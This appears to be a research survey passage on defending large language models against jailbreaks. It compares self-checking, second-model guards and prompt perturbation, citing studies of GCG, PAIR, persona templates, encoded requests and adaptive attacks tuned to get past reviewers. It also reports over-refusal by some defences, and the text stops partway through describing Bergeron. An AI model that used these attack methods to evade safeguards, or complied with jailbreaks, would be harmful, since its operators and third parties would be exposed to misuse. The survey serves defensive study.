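# Three kinds of defence against jailbreaking: self-checking, a second model, and altered prompts

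## What a jailbreak is and how the three kinds of defence differ

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Developers try to prevent jailbreaks through training, and anyone who runs a model can add further defences. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts these added defences into three families. In self-processing, the target model, which answers the user and which all these defences protect, checks itself. In auxiliary-model verification, which the paper calls "additional helper", a second model or an algorithm checks the exchange. In input permutation, the defence alters the prompt, usually in several copies, and compares the results.

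### What safety training does, and why it might fail

Developers first pretrain a chat model to continue text from a very large and varied corpus, then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain categories of request. A common method for the later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe in *JailbreakZoo*, a survey of the field. People rate the model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The trained model tends to refuse those requests, but it can usually still write the forbidden answers.

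*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to a plain request P that the model refuses. The attack counts as successful even if the answer is inaccurate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaking, in which a user works against the model's designer, from the related problem of prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user.

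Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, and most later work starts from them. One is what they call competing objectives. Developers train the same model to produce likely text, follow instructions and be safe, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. To test this, Wei and colleagues took attacks designed to exploit the conflict and removed the part meant to create it. Across 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, one attack's success rate fell from 22% to 6%, and another's fell from 25% to zero. Without any attack, the requests succeeded 3% of the time.

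The other proposed cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. The paper's clearest example is encoded text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests in one encoded form. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer because it mostly couldn't understand them.

From that comparison, they argued that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself, because safety training has to cover each new ability. Fixing one type of attack at a time did not look promising either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of their other attacks worked. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter can't flag a request written in an encoding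 it can't read. This is a concern when using a small model to guard a large one.

Both causes are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had only outside access to GPT-4 and Claude and called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

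### What the attacker can see and search

For someone building a defence, the most useful way to classify attacks is by the access they need. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute with them. One kind of black-box attacker sees the model's text answers and its scores for possible outputs, and another sees only the answers.

Gradient-based attacks need white-box access to at least one model. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG searches for a string to append to a harmful request, using the model's gradients to choose which changes to try. It scores each candidate by how likely the model is to begin its answer compliantly, because a model that begins this way tends to continue.

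Keeping a model's parameters secret gives only partial protection, because strings found using open models sometimes work on closed ones. Zou and colleagues report that such strings worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 2.1% on Claude.

GCG strings have two weaknesses that many defences exploit. They look like gibberish, so they have high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000. They are also brittle. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in the string could cut the attack's success rate below 1%.

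Templates, by contrast, take very little effort to use. Someone writes a fixed text with a slot for the request, and anyone with a chat window can paste it in. A template that works for many different requests is called a universal jailbreak. Some templates stop working on newer models, while others remain effective. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three well-known persona templates on 100 harmful goals. Each succeeded on at least 95 with Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and on at most one with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A template that disguises the request as a different kind of task still succeeded on 98 goals with GPT-4o and 60 with Claude Sonnet 4.

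An attacker can also have another language model write the jailbreak. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method in which an attacking model proposes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model revises the prompt. The attacker needs only the target's text responses. With Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests, using about ten queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with a budget of roughly 256,000 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests with Llama 2 and on none with Claude 2.

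The term "semantic jailbreak" describes the text of an attack, regardless of who or what wrote it. For Pratap and colleagues, the prompt must be fluent language with ordinary perplexity and must contain no compact piece whose removal would make the attack fail. The harmful content is in the prompt's meaning, sometimes spread over several messages that are each innocent. Sources disagree about which attacks qualify. Chao and colleagues say that PAIR produces semantic jailbreaks, while Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with GCG among "token-level" attacks. Readers may therefore need to check which prompts a paper used when it says that a defence stops semantic attacks.

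Any of these methods becomes an adaptive attack when the attacker designs or tunes it against the defended system. Wei and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for an attacker who picks the next prompt after reading the last answer. The stricter sense, from Nasr and colleagues, matters more for judging a defence, because their adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

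### One request, three defences

Suppose a user wants help forging a prescription and wraps the request in a jailbreak that works on the undefended target model.

A self-processing defence uses only the target model. It may surround the user's message with a reminder to refuse harmful tasks, in which case the check is how the target responds to a longer prompt that still contains the jailbreak. Alternatively, the target answers first and then reviews what it wrote. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) put the finished answer into a new prompt and ask whether it is harmful. Their reviewer receives the forging instructions without the user's message, so the jailbreak's wording can influence it only if the answer repeats that wording. RAIN, which Xu and colleagues class as self-processing, instead checks during writing. The model assesses each short stretch of text as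 it goes and backs up if the stretch is unsafe.

In auxiliary-model verification, a separate model checks the prompt or the answer. This is often a guard model, which is trained to label text as allowed or not allowed. A checker placed before the target reads only the user's prompt, so it has to detect the forgery request through the attacker's disguise. If it succeeds, the target never runs, which saves computation. A checker placed after the target can read the prompt and the answer together. This makes its job easier, because usable forging instructions look harmful even when the request was disguised as harmless fiction. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that the same guard model can pass a prompt when it reads the prompt alone and flag it once the answer is attached. However, checking afterwards means that the target has already written the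 harmful text and the user has to wait for the check.

Input permutation changes the prompt itself. SmoothLLM, the standard example, makes several copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The target answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns one answer from the majority side. If the changes break the jailbreak in eight copies out of ten, the system returns one of the eight refusals instead of the forging instructions produced by the other two. No component has to recognise the jailbreak in the prompt. The defence relies on small changes breaking a jailbreak more easily than an ordinary request, which is true of GCG strings but much less obviously true of a fluent story.

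The family's name, "permutation", is misleading because a permutation is strictly a reordering, and these methods insert, replace, delete or mask text. Most papers say "perturbation", which is also what Xu and colleagues mean. They define the family partly by its purpose of countering attacks that exploit gradients, although later members are meant to counter a wider range of attacks. One example is semantic smoothing, which paraphrases or summarises the prompt. Their overview also describes SmoothLLM as dropping parts of the input at random, whereas Robey and colleagues insert or replace characters.

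### Where the sorting is unclear

Perplexity filters are an awkward case. For a prompt x of n tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

$$PPL(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where P is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. Xu and colleagues count this as a helper, though the "helper" may be no more than a formula and a cut-off. As Jin and colleagues point out, the model that supplies the probabilities can even be the target. Xu and colleagues' version needed the target's own output scores, so they could not run it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A filter that takes its probabilities from a separate open model would not have that problem.

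*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a general method for smoothing in which a judge assesses every answer before the vote. The judge can be a crude search for a target phrase or another language model. If it is a language model, the defence belongs to both the altered-prompt and second-model families and inherits the judge's mistakes. Erase-and-check, which Xu and colleagues also list under input permutation, is even closer to the second-model family. It deletes stretches of the prompt and passes each remainder to a safety filter, so the filter, rather than the target model, examines the altered copies.

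Defences that use a second copy of the target model as a reviewer are harder to classify. Phute and colleagues let the reviewer be another instance of the target, but they also tested GPT-3.5 reviewing Llama 2's answers and the reverse. Xu and colleagues class the method as self-processing, while Jin and colleagues describe the reviewer as an auxiliary model. It makes sense to classify the defence by whose parameters do the judging. If they are the target's, the reviewer probably shares the target's blind spots however many copies are running, and the defence is self-processing. A different model has its own training and weaknesses.

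Some defences fall outside the scheme. Safety training and other fine-tuning change the target model instead of adding a check. Other defences read the target's internal activations or gradients while it runs. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call these "intra-processing" guardrails, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) uses the same term. They require access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed model does not have, although they arguably count as self-processing because they use "the LLM's own capabilities". Wang and colleagues sort defences by when they act (before, during or after the model's run), and Luo and Han use six stages, from training to a guard on the output. Sorting by stage is more useful for someone assembling a system. Sorting into the three families better shows what a defence depends on, and therefore how it is likely to break.

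### How to measure success

Xu and colleagues use three ratios that recur throughout this literature, sometimes under other names.

| Measure | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | c / n | c harmful questions that got a harmful answer, out of n asked |
| Defence passing rate (DPR) | f / m | f malicious prompts that the defence wrongly let through, out of m |
| Benign success rate (BSR) | s / t | s harmless prompts that got through, out of t |

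A defence's passing rate has to be read alongside its benign success rate (BSR), because a defence that blocks everything also has a low passing rate. Blocking a harmless request is a false refusal, and the false refusal rate is 1 − BSR. In the Llama 2 tests, a product called Aegis blocked every malicious prompt, but it also blocked all 805 harmless ones.

ASR and DPR have different denominators, so they are not interchangeable. When Xu and colleagues ran GCG against Vicuna, 124 of 882 queries succeeded. These covered 33 of the 60 test questions, for an ASR of 55%. The 124 successful prompts became the m in the defence tests, so DPR there is the share of working jailbreaks that a defence misses. This is a harder test than a random sample of attack attempts. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when both the guardrail allows the exchange and the target's answer is harmful,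 so they report the rate of passing the guardrail separately from the ASR.

The number of attempts allowed per goal can change an ASR a lot even when the model stays the same, so an ASR reported without that number is hard to interpret. Luo and Han count a goal as jailbroken if any attempt within a fixed budget succeeds. Under that rule, plain harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna on 58 of 100 goals with five queries per goal, and on 98 with eighty.

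The other is the judge that decides which answers are harmful. Early work often used a list of refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of them, so even a nonsensical reply could count. Xu and colleagues reported that such a list was 78% accurate, compared with 92% for the classifier they trained. Language models also make mistakes as judges. On 100 prompts and answers labelled by three experts, Chao and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority 88% of the time. Llama Guard, a purpose-built guard model, agreed 76% of the time and missed 47% of the jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard as their judge because it rarely labelled a harmless answer as harmful, so their success rates for PAIR are probably too low.

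## Making the model check itself

A self-processing defence can act before the target model answers, while it writes, or after it has finished. The early methods, from 2023 and 2024, add instructions to the prompt or run the model several times. A newer approach, dating from the end of 2024, trains the model to reason about a safety policy before it replies. Much of the work since then tests how much this reasoning helps against jailbreaks.

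### Reminders before the answer

The simplest method, the self-reminder, dates from 2023. The operator puts a safety instruction in the system prompt, the fixed text a model receives before every user message, and a short reminder after the user's message. The defence works only if the model follows these reminders over the attacker's instructions.

Goal prioritisation, also from 2023, targets the conflict between helpfulness and safety that Wei and colleagues blamed for many jailbreaks. The added prompt tells the model which goal comes first when the two conflict. *Evolving Security in LLMs* (Shang and Wei, 2025) treats it as representative of defences that rely on prompt wording. In intention analysis, from 2024, the model first states what the user is trying to get, then uses that statement when it answers. This should help with disguised requests, because a plain statement that the user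 wants to forge a prescription leaves out the story around the request. But the model writes the statement after reading the jailbreak, so a good disguise can distort the statement too.

Kim and Cho (2025), in *Break the Breakout*, measured how much a self-reminder helps. They ran 619 jailbreak prompts, with repeats, against open models of about 7 billion parameters. The reminder cut the attack success rate from 74% to 49% on Starling and from 80% to 64% on Zephyr, neither of which had thorough safety training. Llama 2's chat version, which did have thorough safety training, gave harmful answers only 12% of the time with no added defence. A reminder can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, but it doesn't seem able to create one. Kim and Cho also found that the prompt-based and other training-free defences they compared made answers less helpful.

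### Scoring and rewinding during the answer

A language model normally writes one token at a time and never goes back. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), short for "Rewindable Auto-regressive INference", lets the model go back. The method treats writing as a search through a tree whose branches are short stretches of possible text. It runs the following loop for each stretch of the answer.

1. The model samples several candidate continuations of the text so far, and RAIN records how probable each one is.
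2. RAIN follows the most promising branch until it reaches text that it has not yet explored.
3. The model reads the text up to that point and chooses between two options, "harmful" (scored −1) and "harmless" (scored +1). It does this twice with the labels swapped, and RAIN averages the scores, in case the model simply prefers option A.
4. RAIN updates the value of every stretch on the path to the average score of the texts that begin with it. Alternatives with a similar meaning get a partial update.
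5. The model samples further continuations from the end of the path. RAIN then rewinds to the starting point and keeps all the scores.
6. The search stops when the most-visited continuation has a high enough value, or when it reaches a limit on rounds. RAIN makes that continuation permanent and starts on the next stretch.

In step 2, RAIN picks the branch with the highest value of

$$v + c \cdot p \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

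where v is the branch's average safety score, p is its probability, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to it and its siblings. The constant c, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Without the second term, the search could settle on the first acceptable branch and miss a better one.

RAIN helped large models much more than small ones. Li and colleagues attacked three sizes of Vicuna with GCG, using each model's own gradients. RAIN cut the attack's success rate from 86% to 72% on the 7-billion-parameter version, from 83% to 38% at 13 billion, and from 94% to 19% at 33 billion. This is probably because larger models are better at checking their own text. Li and colleagues tested how well LLaMA models judge whether text they wrote is harmful. The 7-billion-parameter versions were right 52% of the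 time, barely better than chance, while LLaMA 30B reached 81% and Llama 2 70B reached 98%.

The search also matters. When LLaMA 30B wrote 500 answers and picked the one it rated highest, the share of harmless answers rose from 82% to 88%. RAIN raised it to 97% and took about four times as long as ordinary generation, far less time than writing 500 answers. Xu and colleagues still left RAIN out of their comparison because it was too slow.

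These results are for attacks that were not designed to get past the defence. GCG optimised its strings against the model without RAIN, and Li and colleagues state that they do not claim robustness to adaptive attacks. The text that RAIN scores also begins with the user's query, so the model reads the jailbreak during every self-check.

### Reviewing the finished answer

Self-examination has the model check its own output without seeing the jailbreak. In the forged-prescription example, a fresh run of the same model reads only the instructions that the target wrote and a yes-or-no question about whether they contain harmful content. If it answers yes, the user gets a refusal instead of the instructions.

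An attacker must now make the target write something useful that also either passes as harmless to a reader with no context or carries text that misleads that reader. Fooling that reader is the harder part, because the attacker controls the prompt directly but the answer only through the target. However, hiding the prompt can also cause the check to miss text that is harmful only because of what the user plans to do with it. General advice on keeping online searches private looks fine by itself, even if the original request was about hiding a crime.

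Phute and colleagues tested self-examination on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. When asked after the text whether it was harmful, each model flagged 98% of its own harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its own harmless answers, and Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own. When the question came before the text, Llama 2's false alarms rose to 42%, including replies to prompts such as how to open a spreadsheet. On GPT-3.5's harmless answers, the same change raised Llama 2's false alarms from 38% to 80%. This suggests that trying to fix a weak self-check with a sterner reminder to look for harm could make the model flag more harmless answers.

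The 98% figure comes from a small and easy sample. Phute and colleagues picked out explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers by hand, and they tested only hand-written jailbreaks because they could not get GCG to work. Shang and Wei later tested models as reviewers on a larger sample of 2,000 answers that people had labelled. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o and several Llama versions, caught between 86% and 89% of the jailbroken answers, while Llama Guard 3, a trained guard model, caught 59%. Safety-trained reviewers, unlike the others, sometimes refused to assess the most malicious answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable verdict on 6% of the sample. A system that uses such a reviewer should treat a missing verdict as a reason to block the answer.

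In self-refinement, the model also repairs its bad answers. In Kim and Cho's version, the target first answers with no defence. If the answer is harmful, the target writes a critique of it, then uses the critique to write a new answer. The cycle repeats until the answer is safe or the system reaches a limit. One round cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2% on Starling and from 80% to 5% on Zephyr, far below the rates with the self-reminder on the same prompts.

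However, the target model did less of the checking than the method's name suggests. Scores from a separate model, trained to rate how harmful an answer is, determined which answers needed repair. Kim and Cho then used the same scorer to measure the final success rate, so any harmful answer it missed was neither repaired nor counted. Under this report's categories, the method therefore combines self-processing with auxiliary-model verification.

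In Kim and Cho's failed cases, the less safety-trained models tended to judge a harmful answer by whether it did what the user asked, so their self-checks found nothing wrong. To get a useful critique, Kim and Cho had to write its opening words, which assumed there was a problem. Even then, the model sometimes wrote a correct critique followed by another harmful answer, because the jailbreak was still in the prompt and the model followed it again. To prevent this, Kim and Cho put the jailbreak and the harmful answer inside a structured data format, so that the model treated them as material to edit. One round of self-checking then reduced the jailbreaks' success rate to 0.5% on Starling and 1.8% on Zephyr.

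### Whether the checker shares the target's blind spots

A model that can be jailbroken into writing forging instructions may not recognise them as harmful when it checks its own output, because the checker has the same weights as the target and therefore the same gaps in its safety training. Defenders of self-checking reply that judging a text is easier than refusing a cleverly written prompt, since the checker is asked directly about harm and helping the attacker is not part of its task.

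Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this reply in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*. They took 100 harmful requests and added GCG strings optimised against the target model, Vicuna, which complied with 95% of them. They then used Vicuna as its own reviewer. No attacks succeeded when the reviewer was given only the prompt or only the answer, and 3% succeeded when it was given both. The prompt-only result is striking because the reviewer had the same weights and received the same text, including the string that had just overcome the model's refusals. Brown and colleagues conclude that such strings get a model to produce harmful text without damaging its ability to classify it.

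Brown and colleagues also attached the strings to harmless requests, and Vicuna flagged all of them. It still flagged 91% when the added string was GCG's starting text, before any optimisation. The prompt-only reviewer may therefore have been reacting more to odd characters, which semantic jailbreaks don't have, than to harm. The answer-only result is stronger evidence because that reviewer never saw the user's string.

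The reply also depends on the attacker ignoring the reviewer. Brown and colleagues optimised new strings against both the target and the reviewer. The best of these attacks on Vicuna succeeded 59% of the time when the reviewer read the prompt, 67% when it read the answer, and 49% when it read both. In the answer-only case, the attack made the target include text meant for the reviewer in its answer, and every harmful answer the target wrote got past the reviewer. All three figures are below the 95% for the undefended model, partly because an attack that has to influence two runs is less effective on the first.

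A second run of the same model therefore adds an obstacle. But attackers can prepare for it more easily because the reviewer and the target share weights, so anyone with a copy of the target can also practise on the reviewer.

### Training the model to reason about a policy

The methods so far ask an existing model to check itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to train a reasoning model, one that writes out a chain of thought before its answer, to do this without being asked. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives the model sample prompts along with the relevant part of its written safety policy, and collects the model's reasoning and answers. A second model with access to the policy filters these examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from them and trains the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the rules without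 seeing them in the prompt. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

Older training methods used such policies only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. In self-refinement, the model reasons at answer time, but it follows fixed steps and has not learned a policy. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the policy and trains it to reason about that policy at answer time. Because this changes the model's weights, the method does not fit neatly into Xu and colleagues' scheme, but like the rest of this family, it relies on a check at answer time that uses only the target model's own abilities.

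OpenAI's main example is an encoded message asking how to take payments that the police can't trace, with an instruction to answer without printing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing, notes that the encoding is probably a trick, and refuses. Wei and colleagues attributed the success of such attacks to mismatched generalization. Reasoning can get around this problem because it lets the model apply its rule to the decoded meaning. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests.

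Smaller models trained to imitate this reasoning don't gain all of its safety benefits. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained student models of up to 14 billion parameters on the safety reasoning of stronger teachers. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students also failed inconsistently. Many harmful prompts that produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe answers more than half the time when the students answered each prompt eight times. The unsafe answers often still contained a chain of reasoning.

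Pathmanathan and Huang traced these failures to the original model from which each student was trained. The network's internal activity was closer to the original model's for unsafe answers than for safe ones. Selecting the answer least like the original model's, out of the eight, cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, but also lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

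Another of their comparisons is relevant to the problem of blind spots. They tried choosing the answer that the student was most certain of, a technique borrowed from mathematics, where models tend to be more certain of correct answers. Attack success rose by 46% on one benchmark and 87% on another, so the model's confidence in its own answer was a misleading sign of safety.

### Whether more reasoning time stops jailbreaks

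*Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether more reasoning makes a model safer. The researchers varied how much computation OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning, without training them against the attacks. The gains were clearest on tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring any text between two markers. Attack success on these tasks usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. More reasoning also made the models better at resisting 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 harmful requests.

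The same researchers had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without telling them which level they faced. The testers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
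| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the work testers needed for each successful jailbreak. The middle levels hardly differed, and with 20 successes per level, the smaller gaps may be noise. Testers still found their 20 prompts at every level, so extra reasoning made jailbreaks harder to find but did not stop them.

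More reasoning did not help when another language model reworded the harmful requests. The attacker had up to 25 tries per request and succeeded within a few, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mostly to how success was measured. Rewording often removes the stated bad intent, so a helpful answer may not break the target's policy, but the grader still compares that answer with the original request. This is a fair defence of the model, but it is less reassuring to an operator, because the user may still get the information they wanted.

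Open models show a similar split. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, gave 12 of them reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off at the limit, or prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. As its budget grew, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of instructions planted in a document to about 75%. The extra budget made almost no difference on direct harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000.

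Wu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity explains the difference. In their tests with planted instructions, the prompt explicitly told the models to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning helped them apply that rule. With a harmful request, it is often hard to decide whether any rule covers it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) points to another possible cause. It finds that the choice to refuse or comply is already strongly encoded at the start of a model's reasoning, and that later reasoning often has little influence on it. The study did not test jailbreaks, but if the same holds for them, an attack that tips the model towards complying at the start of its reasoning would usually succeed.

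That would make late checks less useful, unless they introduce something new. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) proposes ALIGN3, a method that does this without any training. The model first reasons about how to be helpful. Near the end of that reasoning, the system inserts the safety rules and has the model revise its plan. A final audit against all the rules comes before the answer. The paper reports fewer safety violations for little extra computation. Both findings can be right, because inserting the rules partway through is different from letting a model think for longer by itself.

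Results on more recent commercial models are hard to interpret because an outsider can't see which part of the system refused. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports that its automated attack on GPT-5 succeeded on 14% of test requests at minimal reasoning, 23% at low reasoning and 0% at medium reasoning. But most of the requests at medium reasoning returned an error code and no text from the model, and the researchers suspect that a separate filter blocked them. The rise from 14% to 23% doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning makes a model safer, and the 0% result may have nothing to do with reasoning.

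Self-checking also has limits against gradient-based attacks on images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that images optimised to fool a different model fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. They argue that a safety instruction helps only if the model can still follow instructions when the input is under attack.

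To test this, they told three image-reading models to ignore any text inside a picture, then used the models' gradients to alter the picture so that the model would repeat that text. They tracked the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is further from producing the attacker's text. On the model with the most training against attacked images, adding the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 after 300 steps. The instruction made almost no difference on a model with moderate training of that kind, and the attack succeeded despite it on a model with none. They did not test text jailbreaks, but the pattern matches what Kim and Cho saw with self-reminders, which also left poorly trained models vulnerable.

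Reasoning also creates new ways to attack a model. Zaremba and colleagues found that a prompt could make a model cut its reasoning short, which made an accompanying attack more likely to succeed. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on the larger o1-preview.

The reasoning text can also leak what the answer withholds. Suppose that each token of visible reasoning has at least a small probability p of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one leak in L tokens is then at least

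$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

which approaches 1 as the reasoning gets longer. When Wu and colleagues judged the models by their reasoning instead of their final answers, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. Many open models show their reasoning, and so do some commercial services. For them, a refusal at the end doesn't undo harmful details in the reasoning above it, so an operator who shows users the chain of thought has to check that text as well as the answer.

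## Adding a second model to check prompts and answers

An operator can check prompts and answers with a model or algorithm separate from the target model, and can update or replace this checker without changing the target. The checkers that need the least compute only measure how unusual a prompt's wording is. The more capable ones are language models that evaluate the meaning of the prompt or the answer.

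### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. If a language model gives the prompt's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula given earlier simplifies to:

$$PPL = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is about 4.5. If every token has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking each token from 1,000 equally likely options.

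Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small open model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, as noted earlier. They then left out prompts that still had GCG's starting text, which don't work as attacks, and none of the rest scored below 200.

Harmless prompts can also have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these were very short, and the high scores tended to come from code, mathematics, misspellings or words in other languages. In a short prompt, one unlikely token has a large effect on the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which adding a second "d" to the end of "This film is good" raises GPT-2's perplexity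 from 137 to 1,045, enough for a filter with a threshold of 1,000 to block the sentence.

GCG prompts are rarely that short, because each consists of a full request followed by a long string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in their test data and largely solved the problem of false alarms, but it missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people.

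Long prompts cause the opposite problem, because ordinary text lowers the average perplexity and can hide a strange string. For example, a 10-token request with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token string with a perplexity of 10,000, has an overall perplexity of about 1,260, so a threshold of 1,000 would flag it. If the attacker adds 100 tokens of ordinary text, also with a perplexity of 20, the overall perplexity falls to about 52 and the prompt passes.

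A windowed filter avoids this by scoring the prompt in short chunks and blocking it if any chunk scores too high. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both versions, with chunks of ten tokens. The threshold was the highest score among a set of harmful requests with no attack string. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed either filter. However, the plain filter flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one flagged 9%, averaged over five models. The paper called dropping that many harmless requests untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead.

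Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, tried to find the attack string itself. Their method labels each token as ordinary (c = 0) or part of an attack (c = 1), and chooses the labels that minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i\log p_{1,i}\right] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

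Here p₀ is the probability that a language model gives the token, and p₁ is the probability it would have if every printable token were equally likely. The first sum favours the attack label when the token is more likely under a random draw than under the language model. The second adds a penalty of λ each time the label changes, and μ sets how readily the method labels tokens as an attack in general. Labelling a single rare word in the middle of a sentence as an attack would take two label changes, which add more to the total than one token can take off. A long string of unlikely tokens at the end needs only one change, and each token reduces the total further.

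This method separated all 107 prompts with GCG strings from 107 without them. It worked even with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor. But the prompts without strings were plain English requests from the same collection, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms on code or other languages. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) lists technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon as harmless material that can have high perplexity. An operator also can't reuse a threshold with a different scoring model, because perplexities from different language models are not comparable (*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, 2024).

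The main weakness is that perplexity depends on a prompt's wording, not its purpose. A well-written story that asks for help forging a prescription is about as predictable as any other story. The hand-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas collected scored in the same range as regular text. Algorithms can also produce fluent attacks. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes attack strings with a median perplexity of 23 and finds that a filter set at 1,000 is not enough to stop them. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that attackers who optimise against the filter can produce prompts with lower perplexity than natural ones.

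Perplexity filters are still useful because they need so little computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that one worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones. It also notes that the filter may need no extra computation, since a language model already calculates the probabilities the filter uses as it runs.

### Bergeron: a second model that advises the first

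Catching a fluently written jailbreak requires a checker that can understand the request. *Bergeron* (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a second language model to advise the target model. The second model needs no special training, only instructions and a few examples.

1. The second model reads the user's prompt. If it finds unsafe content or signs of an attack, it writes a critique.
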